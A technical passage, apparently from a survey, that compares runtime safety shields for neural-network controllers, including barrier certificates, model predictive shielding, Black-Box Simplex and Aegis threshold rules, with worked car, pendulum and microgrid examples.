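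To fix this, the shield should compute the lowest value of ĥ(s, a, δ) for δ between 0 and η, subtract λ(a), and override if the result is not positive. This adds little computation because ĥ is a polynomial in the single variable δ. The original test is enough when the margin only falls during a period, as the car's does, or when its graph over the period is concave, because the lowest point is then at one end of the period. The original test also establishes that the system is recoverable at the end of the period, so the flaw affects only what happens between decisions.

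### The microgrid test

Damare and colleagues tested the condition on a microgrid, a small power network that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. Theirs has solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The neural policy controls the output voltage of the solar panels' inverter, which must stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kV. The backup program is a droop controller, a standard type of voltage regulator. The control period is 3.2 milliseconds.

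One experiment tested how early the shield steps in by replacing the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. In 100 runs with a degree-4 prediction, the shield switched to the backup program after 127.4 steps on average. Without the shield, the voltage passed its limit after 130.2 steps, which is 2.8 steps, or about 9 milliseconds, later. Some of that margin may have been necessary, since even a perfect rule would have to switch while the system could still recover.

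This is good evidence that the condition isn't overcautious when the voltage rises steadily, but that is an easy case because the voltage is unlikely to dip within a period. The trained network never triggered the condition in 100 runs on each of three configurations of the microgrid, so Damare and colleagues used an attack algorithm to find harder cases. They searched 100,000 starting states per configuration for ones in which a small disturbance of the network's input led to a dangerous action, and found 19 in total. The network alone violated the voltage limits from all 19, while the shielded network never did, even though the shielded network's actions arrived one control period late.

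The runs used a detailed power-system simulator, while the certificate was derived from simpler equations. With the backup program in control, the voltages from the two models differed by at most 0.08 per cent in the configuration used for the 100-run test. The shield switched at 0.4921 kV on average, 0.46 per cent below the limit of 0.4944 kV, so this difference was probably too small to matter. But the 2022 condition does not account for it, since λ covers only the error of the Taylor series. The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the design to approximate equations whose error engineers can bound. It also covers systems that switch between modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges. On average, the shield still switched only a few control periods before a violation.

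### Models learned from data

Sometimes nobody has equations good enough to supply such a bound. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the shield learns a Gaussian process model of the dynamics while the network trains. This statistical model gives a variance with each prediction, and the variance is larger where data are scarce, so the shield can be more conservative in unfamiliar states.

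The method replaces recoverability with a probabilistic condition. A state is ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, taking the network's proposed action for one step and following the backup program from then on keeps the system safe for N steps and brings it into a proved invariant within that time. Unlike recoverability as defined earlier, this condition depends on the network's proposed action as well as the state.

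To check it, the shield predicts a mean and a spread for each of the N steps and draws an ellipsoid around each mean. Every ellipsoid must lie in the safe set, and the last must also lie in the invariant. For ε = 0.00001, the ellipsoids extend about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean, so if the predicted distance to a wall had a standard deviation of 5 cm, the shield would require a predicted gap of at least 21 cm. Random simulation would be a poor substitute for these formulas because the shield would need about 300,000 simulated recoveries without a failure at every decision to show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in 100,000.

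If the system starts in the invariant and step t has a tolerance of ε_t, the probability of a safety violation over the whole run is at most the sum of the tolerances. A constant tolerance eventually makes this bound useless. With ε_t = 0.00001 and ten decisions a second, the sum reaches 1 in less than three hours. The tolerances can shrink over time to keep their sum small, but then the ellipsoids must grow, which makes the shield stricter.

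A further theorem connects the ellipsoids to the real system. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth enough, that the true distributions are close to Gaussian, and that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its errors are in proportion to the uncertainty it predicts. The calibration may fail with probability δ, so the overall guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. A smaller problem is that the ellipsoids' width gives the stated probability for only one flat boundary at one step. With several boundaries and N steps, the chances of error add up, so a strict guarantee would need a smaller ε at each check.

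Calibration is worst early in training, and the shielded system violated its safety limits for a time. By the end of training, its measured probability of staying safe was 1 on all ten simulated tasks. CPO, the learning algorithm in Anderson's comparison that has no safety guarantee, reached 1 on only two. The shielded system also earned or tied for the highest reward among fully safe methods on seven tasks.

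On one of the others, balancing a pole on a cart that should also move at a target speed, it earned 30.7 against CPO's 152, and CPO was safe 98 per cent of the time. Two shields that had the exact equations of motion earned only 43.2 and 65.1 on that task, which suggests that most of the loss came from enforcing safety strictly rather than from having to learn the model.

The method still needs a backup program and a proved invariant from the start, so its users must already know a fair amount about the system. The hardest task, Hopper, showed how heavily the method can depend on the program and invariant. In this simulation of a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the network at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, but its score of 1,000 came entirely from the bonus for not falling. The theoretical guarantee was also modest, because a tolerance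 of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps gives a safety probability of only 90 per cent.

### Checking that the machine still obeys the model

The real machine may exceed whatever error a model allows for. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method published by Mitsch and Platzer in 2016 that derives runtime checks from the verified model, with a proof that the checks are correct. Some checks vet the controller's decisions, as a Simplex monitor does, and others compare the machine's actual behaviour with the model.

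A model check tests whether the model permits any motion from the state at one decision to the state at the next. ModelPlex turns this question into arithmetic conditions on the two states in advance. If every step passes, the model allows the machine's whole history, so the safety proof covers it, as it does every history the model allows.

In the model of the car with worn brakes, one period of full braking reduces the speed by between 0.45 and 0.5 m/s. Suppose the road is wet and the speed falls from 10 to 9.6 m/s. The check fails because the speed has dropped by only 0.4 m/s, which means the car is braking at 4 m/s². If the shield started braking at the last permitted moment, 11.11 m from the wall, the car is now 10.13 m away and needs 11.52 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 3.3 m/s.

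A failed check therefore cannot restore the guarantee. The machine was safe up to the last step that passed, but the proof no longer applies after that. Full braking is still the best the car can do, but it may not be enough. An early failure is far more useful because it leaves time to adopt a more cautious margin. At 30 m from the wall, for example, a car that braked at 4 m/s² would need only 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. However, the check tests the brakes only when the car uses them, so a network that accelerates or coasts all the way to the edge of the invariant can pass every check without producing any evidence about the brakes.

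Sensor noise weakens the checks further. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose sensors do not reveal the exact state. A check must accept any readings that a permitted motion could have produced. If each of the car's speed readings can be off by 0.05 m/s, the check has to accept any measured drop from 0.35 to 0.6 m/s, so the drop of 0.4 m/s on the wet road would pass. Readings one second apart would expose the problem, because the speed should have fallen by at least 4.5 m/s and the measured drop would still be off by at most 0.1 m/s, but the car would travel another 8 m in that time.

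## Looking further ahead: simulating the backup program before accepting an action

The one-step rule and its worst-case variants need an invariant proved in advance. For a system with many state variables, a solver may find no invariant, or one so small that the network can hardly perform its task. Small invariants are often easy to find, though. For example, a car stopped in front of a wall stays there as long as the backup program holds the brakes, so the states at rest form an invariant that can be found without a solver.

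A shield can use such a small set as a destination, called the terminal set. Before accepting an action, the shield simulates the network taking that action and the backup program then taking over. It accepts the action only if the simulated system safely reaches the terminal set within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, call a safe set explicit if engineers write it down in advance, and implicit if simulations of the backup program define it. By their definition, the implicit set is the set of recoverable states. The shield doesn't need a formula for this set, because it only has to check whether the network's action leads to a state in it.

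### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In state s, with a horizon of N, the shield does the following:

1. Compute the network's action a and predict the next state, s₀ = f(s, a).
2. If the simulated state is in the terminal set, accept a. If it is unsafe, refuse a.
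3. Otherwise, simulate the backup program for one period and repeat step 2 with the new state.
4. If none of the first N simulated states is in the terminal set, refuse a.

If the shield rejects the network's action, the backup program acts in s. If the shield accepts it, the network acts for only one period, and the shield then runs a new simulation from the resulting state.

For the car, the terminal set can be the states at rest with d ≥ 0. At 12 m and 10 m/s, the network proposes full acceleration, which would take the car to 10.99 m and 10.2 m/s. From there, the simulated car brakes for 21 periods and stops 0.586 m from the wall, so the shield accepts the action if N is at least 22. At the next decision, the simulated car hits the wall before it stops, so the shield refuses. The one-step rule gave the same decisions and the same 0.586 m margin, but simulating the car does not require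 the formula d − v²/10.

The result of each check depends on one simulated step with the network's action and at most N − 1 steps with the backup program, so each decision takes O(N) computation. A proof made in advance has to cover every state, which can take exponentially more work as the number of state variables grows. If a simulation runs out of time, the shield can safely count it as a failure.

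### The induction again

A state passes if the backup program, simulated from that state, safely reaches the terminal set within the horizon. The claim is that the system's current state passes at every decision. Bastani assumes that the system starts in the terminal set, so the claim is true at the first decision, but any starting state that passes would be enough. Now suppose that the system is in state s at some decision and that s passes.

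- If the shield accepts the network's action, the next state is s₀, which has just passed.
- If the shield overrides, the backup program acts from s. Since s passes, the backup program reaches the terminal set from s in some number of steps k. If k is at least 1, the system has now taken the first of those steps and needs only k − 1 more. If k is 0, the system is already in the terminal set, which the backup program never leaves. Either way, the next state passes.

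Every state that passes is safe, so the system is safe at every decision. As with the one-step rule, the shield should also check the states between decisions, which it can do by simulating in steps shorter than the control period.

Only the k = 0 case needs a proof in advance. Outside the terminal set, the backup program can be anything, even another neural network, because the shield checks each recovery before relying on it.

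### Why simulating the network is not enough

Simulating the network itself for a second or so and accepting its action if no collision occurs is unsound, because the action may leave the car unable to stop in time. Suppose the car is 42 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the network proposes full acceleration at this and every later step. The car would cover 21 m in the next second, so a one-second lookahead finds no collision and accepts the action. The one-step rule rejects it because it would reduce the 2 m margin by 2.814 m.

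One period later, the car is 39.99 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s and needs 40.80 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash. The lookahead still accepts the next nine proposals, because the crash is more than a second away. When it first rejects one, the car is 21 m from the wall at 22 m/s, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 16.6 m/s.

A two-second lookahead would have caught this network, which reaches the wall in 1.92 s, but with a network that brakes slightly too gently, it would detect the crash too late. Braking at 4 m/s² from the same starting point, the car hits the wall after 3 s. By the time the lookahead detects the crash, the car is 22.4 m from the wall at 15.6 m/s and needs 24.3 m to stop. Long lookaheads also reject harmless actions. At 100 m and 10 m/s, ten seconds of full acceleration would take the car through the wall, but the car has 90 m of margin and the shield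 could still intervene later.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built a shield that accepts an action if at least one sequence of H actions beginning with it avoids a violation, whether or not the network would choose the later actions. With H = 5, the shield made two game-playing networks satisfy all the properties whose violations always come from recent actions, such as not overheating a gun. It could not prevent a bowling ball from missing every pin, because the throw happened hundreds of frames before the miss. The computation required can grow quickly with H. The console's 18 possible actions already give about 1.9 million sequences of five, although the shield tries the network's own sequence first and seldom needs to search far.

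In the car example, this rule with a one-second horizon would do worse than simulating the network. It would keep accepting full acceleration while braking afterwards could still delay the crash beyond one second. After that, no action would pass, so the rule would fall back on the network's choice. The car would hit the wall at 23.8 m/s, the same speed as without a shield.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes how a violation may follow its cause by more steps than the shield looks ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduces this problem by adding a safety critic, a learned estimate of the danger beyond the last simulated step. A terminal set addresses the same problem with a proof of safety beyond that step.

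### What the horizon does

A short horizon makes model predictive shielding overcautious, but not unsafe. With rest as the terminal set and N = 10, the shield tests s₀ and the next nine states, so it simulates nine periods of braking. These slow the car by 4.5 m/s, so the shield rejects any action that would take the car above that speed, even if the wall is a kilometre away.

In general, the speed limit is 0.5(N − 1) m/s, so 20 m/s requires N = 41 and 30 m/s requires N = 61. Once the horizon covers the longest stop the car will ever have to make, the shield accepts exactly the same actions as the one-step rule, and increasing N further changes nothing.

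Enlarging the terminal set also helps. Suppose engineers have proved an invariant only for low speeds, namely the states with v ≤ 5 and h ≥ 0. The car then only has to slow to 5 m/s in nine periods of braking, so with N = 10 the limit rises to 9.5 m/s. If the terminal set is the whole invariant h ≥ 0, N = 1 is enough and the algorithm becomes the one-step rule.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports a similar pattern for its shield, which predicts an ellipsoid of possible states at each step. Beyond a certain value of N, the shield usually becomes hardly any more permissive. In a timing test on the cart-pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, raising N from 5 to 100 made the check take just under nine times as long. At N = 100, the check was about 18 times slower with 5,000 random simulations than with ellipsoids.

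Bastani also used a cart-pole, in which the cart had to move right at a target speed while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9°, of upright. His backup program has two parts. A small neural network is meant to bring the cart and pole to rest, and a linear formula balances the pole once it is nearly still. Only the formula needs a proof, and a solver finds the region where it is safe for one position of the cart. The same region, shifted sideways, works for every other position.

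With N = 100, the cart made progress. Without any recovery steps, it could never leave the terminal set and hardly moved. (Bastani labels this version N = 0, but it corresponds to N = 1 in the algorithm above.) The cart was safe in every run with either shield, but it was also safe with the network alone and travelled further, so the shield only reduced performance on this version of the task.

The result changed when Bastani had the networks, which had trained on runs of 200 steps, control the cart for 1,000. The shielded systems remained perfectly safe, while the unshielded network's safety probability fell to essentially zero. Bastani defines this probability as the share of visited states that are safe. It should then have been at least a fifth if the first 200 steps went as before, so the reported figure may instead be the share of runs that stayed safe throughout. On either reading,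 the network had learned to keep the pole up for about as long as its training required.

### When the recovery is partly random

The induction assumes that a real recovery goes exactly as simulated. But if the car's brakes slow it at 4.8 m/s² instead of 5, stopping from 20 m/s takes 41.7 m, 1.7 m more than the simulation predicts.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to systems that receive a random disturbance at every step. The backup program plans a path to a resting state, then recalculates its actions each period to stay close to that path. To test a state, the shield simulates many recoveries with random disturbances and fits a box around the simulated states at each step. The boxes form a tube around the planned path. The state passes if the whole tube is safe and its last box lies inside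 the terminal set.

A sampled tube can be much narrower than a worst-case margin. Suppose the car's braking varies at random between 4.5 and 5 m/s² from one period to the next. Strong and weak periods largely cancel out, so stopping from 10 m/s takes about 10.5 m, seldom more than 25 cm either way. The worst-case margin allows for 11.1 m. But the narrow tube is valid only if the variation is independent from period to period. A car with worn brakes that give 4.5 m/s² every time would need the full 11.1 m to stop, which is well outside the tube.

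Overrides also become more complicated, because the backup program now has a plan in progress. The test assumes a new plan made in the tested state, so it does not cover a plan that is already half carried out. The shield therefore stores the current plan and checks it again at each decision:

1. If the state predicted for the network's action passes, discard the stored plan and accept the action.
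2. Otherwise, if there is a stored plan and the state predicted for its next action passes, continue with the plan.
3. Otherwise, make a new plan from the current state and take its first action.

The last case is acceptable because the test at the previous decision already covered a new plan starting near the system's current state.

The resulting guarantee covers one step at a time. If the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next one very probably is too. Li and Bastani point out that this does not make an unlimited run safe, because a large enough disturbance could come at any step.

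Even the one-step guarantee needs many samples. Their experiments used 1,500 samples to estimate the tube. For four state variables and 99 per cent confidence, their formula then allows a chance of about 16 per cent that the state falls outside its box at any given step. Added up over seven steps, this exceeds 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. To save time, they also computed the boxes only once, from a fixed state, and estimated the terminal set by sampling instead of proving it invariant. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee and that the method was still too slow for production systems.

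The main evidence for the robust version is therefore its test results. It had no violations in 150 runs on each of three simulated tasks, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 per cent. Ordinary model predictive shielding was only slightly safer than the unshielded network on these tasks, so most of the safety gain came from allowing for the disturbances. On the hardest task, steering a vehicle-like particle around randomly placed obstacles, the robust shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20 per cent.

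### Storing a plan that has already passed

Bastani's recovery program needs no proof, but when it takes over, it must do what it did in the simulation. Some useful controllers aren't guaranteed to do this. For example, a controller that searches for a good sequence of actions until its time runs out may find a different sequence on the next attempt, or none.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by storing the commands themselves. At each decision, the backup program receives the network's command and adds its own commands to make a complete plan. The shield checks that the plan keeps the system safe at every step, and that repeating the plan's last command forever would also be safe. It replaces the stored plan with the new one only if both checks pass. The shield then carries out the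 first command of the stored plan, and deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

For the car at 12 m and 10 m/s, the plan could be to accelerate for one period and then repeat the braking command. This plan passes the check, so the car accelerates, and only braking remains in the stored plan. At the next decision, the network proposes acceleration again, but the new plan fails, so the car brakes. It would also brake if the backup program had crashed or returned nonsense, because the shield has already stored the braking plan.

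The safety proof assumes that the system starts with a safe plan. The stored plan then always remains safe from the current state, because the shield only removes the command just carried out or replaces the plan with another that has passed its check. A second theorem gives conditions under which the shield never overrides the network. Every command from the network must leave the system in a state from which some safe plan exists, the backup program must find a safe plan whenever there is one, and the shield's check must accept that plan. The second condition is demanding, so in practice a poor backup program reduces performance but not safety.

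Unlike a program that steers towards a target, a stored list of commands can't react to events such as the car going faster than expected, so the range of possible states widens along the plan. Mehmood and colleagues computed these ranges for seven robots with 28 state variables in total. This took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, and the robots had 300 milliseconds between decisions.

Their other example used networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, but with larger groups of simulated F-16s. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. The shield, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the smallest distance with the shield was 1,500.5 feet.

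These simulations did not have to keep up with real flight. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 one after another would be less than four times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, the shield could simulate only about seven seconds ahead. A real system would probably need faster code or several processors working in parallel.

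The test at the end of a plan needs as much care as the simulation. In the robot example, a plan may end once the robots are moving in straight lines that do not cross, and Mehmood and colleagues conclude that no collision can follow. But they define a collision as two robots coming within 1.7 units of each other, which can happen on lines that never cross. Suppose one robot is moving in a straight line at 1.5 units per second, and another is 5 units ahead and 0.5 units to the side, moving in the same direction at 1 unit per second. Ten seconds later, the first robot passes the second at a distance of 0.5 units. The shield should calculate the closest approach of each pair, which is a simple formula when both robots move at constant velocity. The simulated robots were leaving a circle in different directions, so the error may never have mattered there.

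### Compared with a precomputed invariant

If engineers can find a large invariant, checking it is faster than simulating the backup program. In the docking simulations by Dunlap and colleagues, the shield that simulated its backup program took 11.31 times as long as the one with an explicit safe set, though it simulated only five seconds ahead. Part of the difference comes from the backup programs themselves, since the simulated one had to steer the spacecraft to a parking orbit, while the other applied a simpler correction. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit sets wherever engineers can define them.

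For large systems, an invariant can be too large to write down easily. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for two state variables, but about 144 million for the 240 variables of the 15 aircraft. Lookup tables also grow quickly. The original table for the two-aircraft collision avoidance system took up hundreds of gigabytes, so its developers compressed it into neural networks. A simulating shield stores only a model, a backup program, a terminal set and perhaps one plan.

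Simulation has its clearest advantage in environments that nobody anticipated. To prove an invariant for every possible arrangement of obstacles, engineers must include the obstacles' positions in the state, and ten obstacles on a plane add 20 variables. A simulating shield reads the positions from its sensors and checks one recovery against them. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) encountered this difference when they compared methods on 13 tasks in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They could use model predictive shielding on all 13, but they ran Revel, Anderson's method with precomputed shields, on only the five without moving obstacles, because Revel needs a worst-case model that is hard to write for the other eight. Their own method plans a better recovery action when the shield rejects the network's action.

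*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that this whole family of methods, simulation included, still depends on knowing which states are safe. On an unfamiliar road, the shield can check a simulated stop only as far as the car's sensors reach. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 m. If the sensors reach only 30 m, the shield has to assume a wall just beyond that, which limits the car to about 17 m/s even on an empty road.

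## Comparing actions instead of predicting states

Every rule so far depends on predicting where the network's action would take the system. Aegis, the method that Shi and colleagues developed, makes no prediction while the system runs. It computes the action K(s) that the backup program would take in the current state s and compares the network's action a with it:

- if |a − K(s)| > λ, return K(s);
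- otherwise, return a.

The threshold λ is a fixed number. The idea is that the program's action is safe, so an action close to it should be safe too. The difficulty is deciding how close it has to be.

Zhang and Cho (2016) used this comparison earlier, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, to train a network in a racing simulator. A rule-based driver was meant to take over whenever the squared difference between its steering angle and the network's exceeded a threshold. A second network learned to predict when this would happen, so the system didn't have to consult the rule-based driver at every step.

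### Two shields for one quadcopter

The quadcopter's polynomial shield, built with the method of Zhu and colleagues, predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial with 15 coefficients. The Aegis shield for the same quadcopter uses three numbers: the two coefficients of its backup action, K = −0.48η − 1.29ω, and its threshold, 0.59. Here η is the angle and ω is the angular velocity.

At η = 1 and ω = 0, the program's action is −0.48, so the network's action can be anything from −1.07 to 0.11. Aegis would replace an action of 0.3 with −0.48. The polynomial shield has no fixed range around its own backup action. It would accept 0.3 if the predicted state were in the invariant, and the current state is well inside it.

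Simplifying the polynomial does not provide the same efficiency. When Shi and colleagues reduced its degree from 4 to 1, the older method produced no shield that could guarantee safety.

### Finding the program and the threshold

Aegis first builds a linear model of the system by slightly changing each state variable and the action and measuring how the system's rate of change responds. It then uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory, to compute the backup program's initial coefficients.

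To verify the program, Aegis computes its maximal output admissible set, which contains the states from which the program keeps the linear model within the safety limits forever. Aegis starts with all the safe states, removes those that would become unsafe after one step, then after two, and stops when a further step removes nothing. Wang and Axehill (2026) explain in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* that when the limits apply directly to the state, this is the largest invariant set within them. If the set leaves out any starting states, Aegis adjusts the program's coefficients to earn more reward from those states and checks again. Aegis does not try to make the program imitate the network, because imitating an unsafe network could make the program unsafe.

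The method requires the safe states to form a convex region, such as a range for each variable, so it cannot handle an obstacle that a vehicle may pass on either side.

With the program fixed, Aegis looks for the threshold by simulating the network and the program together. For each candidate λ, it counts the violations V, the overrides I, and the necessary overrides N, those without which a violation would have followed. It then tries to minimise

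log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1).

The first term penalises violations, and the second rewards a high share of necessary overrides. Scoring each candidate threshold takes many simulated runs, so Aegis uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, then tries the threshold with the largest expected improvement.

Under this formula, the search can choose a threshold that produced a violation over one that produced none. With natural logarithms, a threshold with no violations and 9 necessary overrides out of 99 scores −0.09. A threshold with one violation and 80 necessary overrides out of 99 scores 0.69 − 0.80 = −0.11, and the search would choose it because its score is lower. A threshold with two violations can never score lower than one with none, because the violations add 1.10 and the second term is always below 1. Discarding every threshold that produced a violation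 would remove the problem.

### What the verification covers

The verification covers only the case where the program acts at every step on the linear model. Shi and colleagues rely on simulation for the shielded system, in which the network acts most of the time.

The researchers also compared the linear model with the original simulator over 5,000 steps, and the mean squared error between their states averaged about 0.00000003. The match is very close along the paths they tested, but this does not bound the error in every state. For example, the pull of gravity on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, and a model linearised about the upright position replaces the sine with the angle. At 30° this overstates the pull by 4.7 per cent, and simulations in which the pendulum stays near upright hardly test the model at such angles.

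The worked pendulum example in their article also contains a mistake. If the printed matrix gives rates of change, as described in the text, the supposedly verified program lets a pendulum that starts at an angle of 20° and a speed of 20° per second exceed the limit of 30° per second after about half a second. The matrix has the form normally used to calculate the next state, so the mistake is probably in the write-up, not the tool.

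### Results on eight systems

Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield on eight simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Neither shield allowed a violation.

| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Overrides, polynomial shield | Overrides, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 296 | 232 |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 41 | 50 | 45 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 211 | 120 |
| Cart-pole, smaller network | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
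| Cart-pole, larger network | 96 | 826 | 690 |
| Self-driving, 2 m limit | 35 | 147 | 127 |
| Self-driving, 1.5 m limit | 60 | 292 | 139 |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| Average | 79 | 473 | 313 |

Aegis overrode the network less often on every system, though one cart-pole system accounts for nearly two thirds of the total difference. The median reduction was about 19 per cent. The share of necessary overrides was 10.2 per cent higher on average.

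The longer pendulum failed in 166 runs without a shield, yet Aegis prevented every failure with only 120 overrides. Each run that would have failed needs at least one override, so the two counts must come from different starting states or use different definitions. This makes small differences between the shields less informative.

The savings in computation are clearer. Aegis added 1.28 seconds of running time on average, against 2.76 for the polynomial shield, and used 0.85 MB of memory instead of 3.34. An Aegis shield took 112 seconds to build, and a polynomial shield took 337.

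The shield slowed the systems down. The networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, compared with 25.1 for the linear programs alone and 23.6 for the shielded networks. That is a surprisingly long delay for about one override in every three runs. If the tests used comparable runs, each override delayed the system by about 33 steps on average.

Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With the initial program and no refinement, there were 43 violations per 1,000 runs. With the refined program and random thresholds, there were 117, and overrides rose to 642.

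A shield with a verified program and a badly chosen threshold was less safe than no shield. Shi and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that were too strict or too lenient, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The program has sole control at λ = 0, and the network, which averages 79 unsafe runs, has sole control at a very large λ. For the shielded system to exceed 79, some overrides must themselves have led to violations. A likely reason is that the network sometimes took the system outside the program's admissible set, where the program may fail. Comparing actions doesn't detect that the system has left this set.

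### When a threshold can be proved

A comparison rule can be proved safe if the program can tolerate small errors in its own actions. The action the system receives is K(s) + w, where K(s) is the program's action in state s and w is the deviation from it. The deviation is zero when the shield overrides the network and at most λ in size when it accepts the network's action. Whatever the network does, the system therefore behaves as if the program were always in control, with a disturbance of at most λ added to its actions.

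Take a system with one state variable s, which is safe while |s| ≤ 1. Each step changes it to s′ = s + 0.1u, where u is the action, and the program is K(s) = −2s. Then

s′ = s + 0.1(−2s + w) = 0.8s + 0.1w.

If |s| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ λ, then |s′| is at most 0.8 + 0.1λ. This is at most 1 when λ ≤ 2, so the safe set |s| ≤ 1 is invariant. If λ is greater than 2, a network can leave the safe set from s = 1 by adding λ to the program's action.

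A larger threshold would be unsafe even if the system started closer to zero. At λ = 2.1, a network that always adds 2.1 to the program's action pushes the system towards s = 1.05 from any starting state. If the system starts at s = 0, it crosses the limit on the 14th step. Wang and Axehill prove a general version of this result for stable linear systems with bounded disturbances. If the limits contain any set that no disturbance can force the system out of, they also contain the smallest closed set of that kind. In this example, the smallest such set is |s| ≤ λ/2.

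The violation at λ = 2.1 is small, because a system that starts in the safe set never goes beyond 1.05. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) describes a similar property for networks that approximate a controller based on a suitable barrier function. Despite the approximation error, the system stays close to the safe set, which may not be enough.

For nonlinear systems, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) uses a bound L on how far the next state moves per unit of change in the action. An error of at most λ in the action then moves the next state by at most Lλ. The safe controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, with limits strict enough to leave room for such errors. The set of states where the problem has a solution is invariant despite these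 errors. In the example above, L = 0.1, so an error of 2 in the action moves the next state by up to 0.2, which is exactly the room the program leaves when it moves the system from 1 to 0.8.

The networks in this work replace the safe controller, so researchers must also show that the network stays within a set bound of the controller. Alsmeier and colleagues do so with sufficiently dense training data and limits on how sharply the network and the controller can vary. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, use test runs. By their formula, if 1,000 test runs all stay within the bound, we can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 95.7 per cent of all runs do. A comparison rule needs no such evidence, because it overrides every action that exceeds the bound.

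Aegis already has a linear model and a linear program, so an engineer could compute a proved threshold. The engineer would repeat the admissible-set calculation with the disturbance included, then find the largest λ for which the set still contains every starting state. The disturbance could also include a bound on the model's error. This threshold might be stricter than the one Aegis finds by simulation, but it would hold for any network.

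A threshold found by simulation depends on the network used in the simulation. Suppose the network in the one-variable example always proposes −1.5s. It never differs from the program by more than 0.5 and never causes a violation, so the simulations give the same results for λ = 2 and λ = 5. If engineers choose 5 and later retrain the network, the new one might add 3 to the program's action at every step. The shield would allow this, and the system could go from s = 0 to beyond 1 in five steps. Aegis therefore needs a new threshold search for each new network, unlike the rules in the earlier sections.

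### Which actions each rule refuses

In the one-variable example, the one-step rule accepts any action that keeps s′ between −1 and 1. The comparison rule with λ = 2 accepts a much narrower range:

| State | One-step rule accepts | Comparison rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | −10 to 10 | −2 to 2 |
| s = 0.5 | −15 to 5 | −3 to 1 |
| s = 1 | −20 to 0 | −4 to 0 |

At s = 0, an action of 5 would move the system only to 0.5, but the comparison rule rejects it. This is because the same threshold applies at every state, and it has to be small enough for s = 1, where there is least room for error. The rule also rejects strong corrections, such as an action of −10 at s = 1, which would take the system straight to zero but differs from the program's −2 by 8.

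A proved comparison rule can never accept an action that a one-step rule with the same invariant would reject, because the proof shows that every accepted action leads back into the invariant. The lower override counts for Aegis must therefore have another cause, such as a different backup program, a polynomial invariant that is too small, or thresholds larger than a proof would allow.

A small invariant can make the one-step rule reject safe actions that a comparison rule accepts. If a solver had proved only |s| ≤ 0.5 for the example, the one-step rule would reject an action of 1 at s = 0.5, because it leads to 0.6. The comparison rule with λ = 2 would accept this safe action. If its threshold is unproved, however, the comparison rule can also accept unsafe actions. At λ = 2.5, it accepts an action of 0.5 at s = 1, which takes the system to 1.05.

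A fixed threshold works poorly when the backup program serves a different purpose from the network, as in the example of the car approaching the wall. The program always commands −5 m/s², and the brakes hold the car once it has stopped. With λ = 2.5, the network must always brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. A car that starts 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s then stops within 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 m. Any larger threshold would allow a crash from that start. But at λ = 2.5 the network can never coast or accelerate, even a kilometre from the wall. Aegis mostly avoids this problem because its programs steer towards the same target as its networks.

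*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) had already argued that a single threshold is too strict far from danger and too lax near it. In its pendulum experiment, the comparison rule let a partly trained network act in scattered regions where it happened to agree with the expert controller. Many of these regions were dangerous, so a small deviation could matter. Menda and colleagues also required ten separately trained networks to roughly agree on the action. They treated disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar state, and assumed that unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous because the expert avoids danger. This second condition can help when no model is available, but it does not prove that the action is safe.

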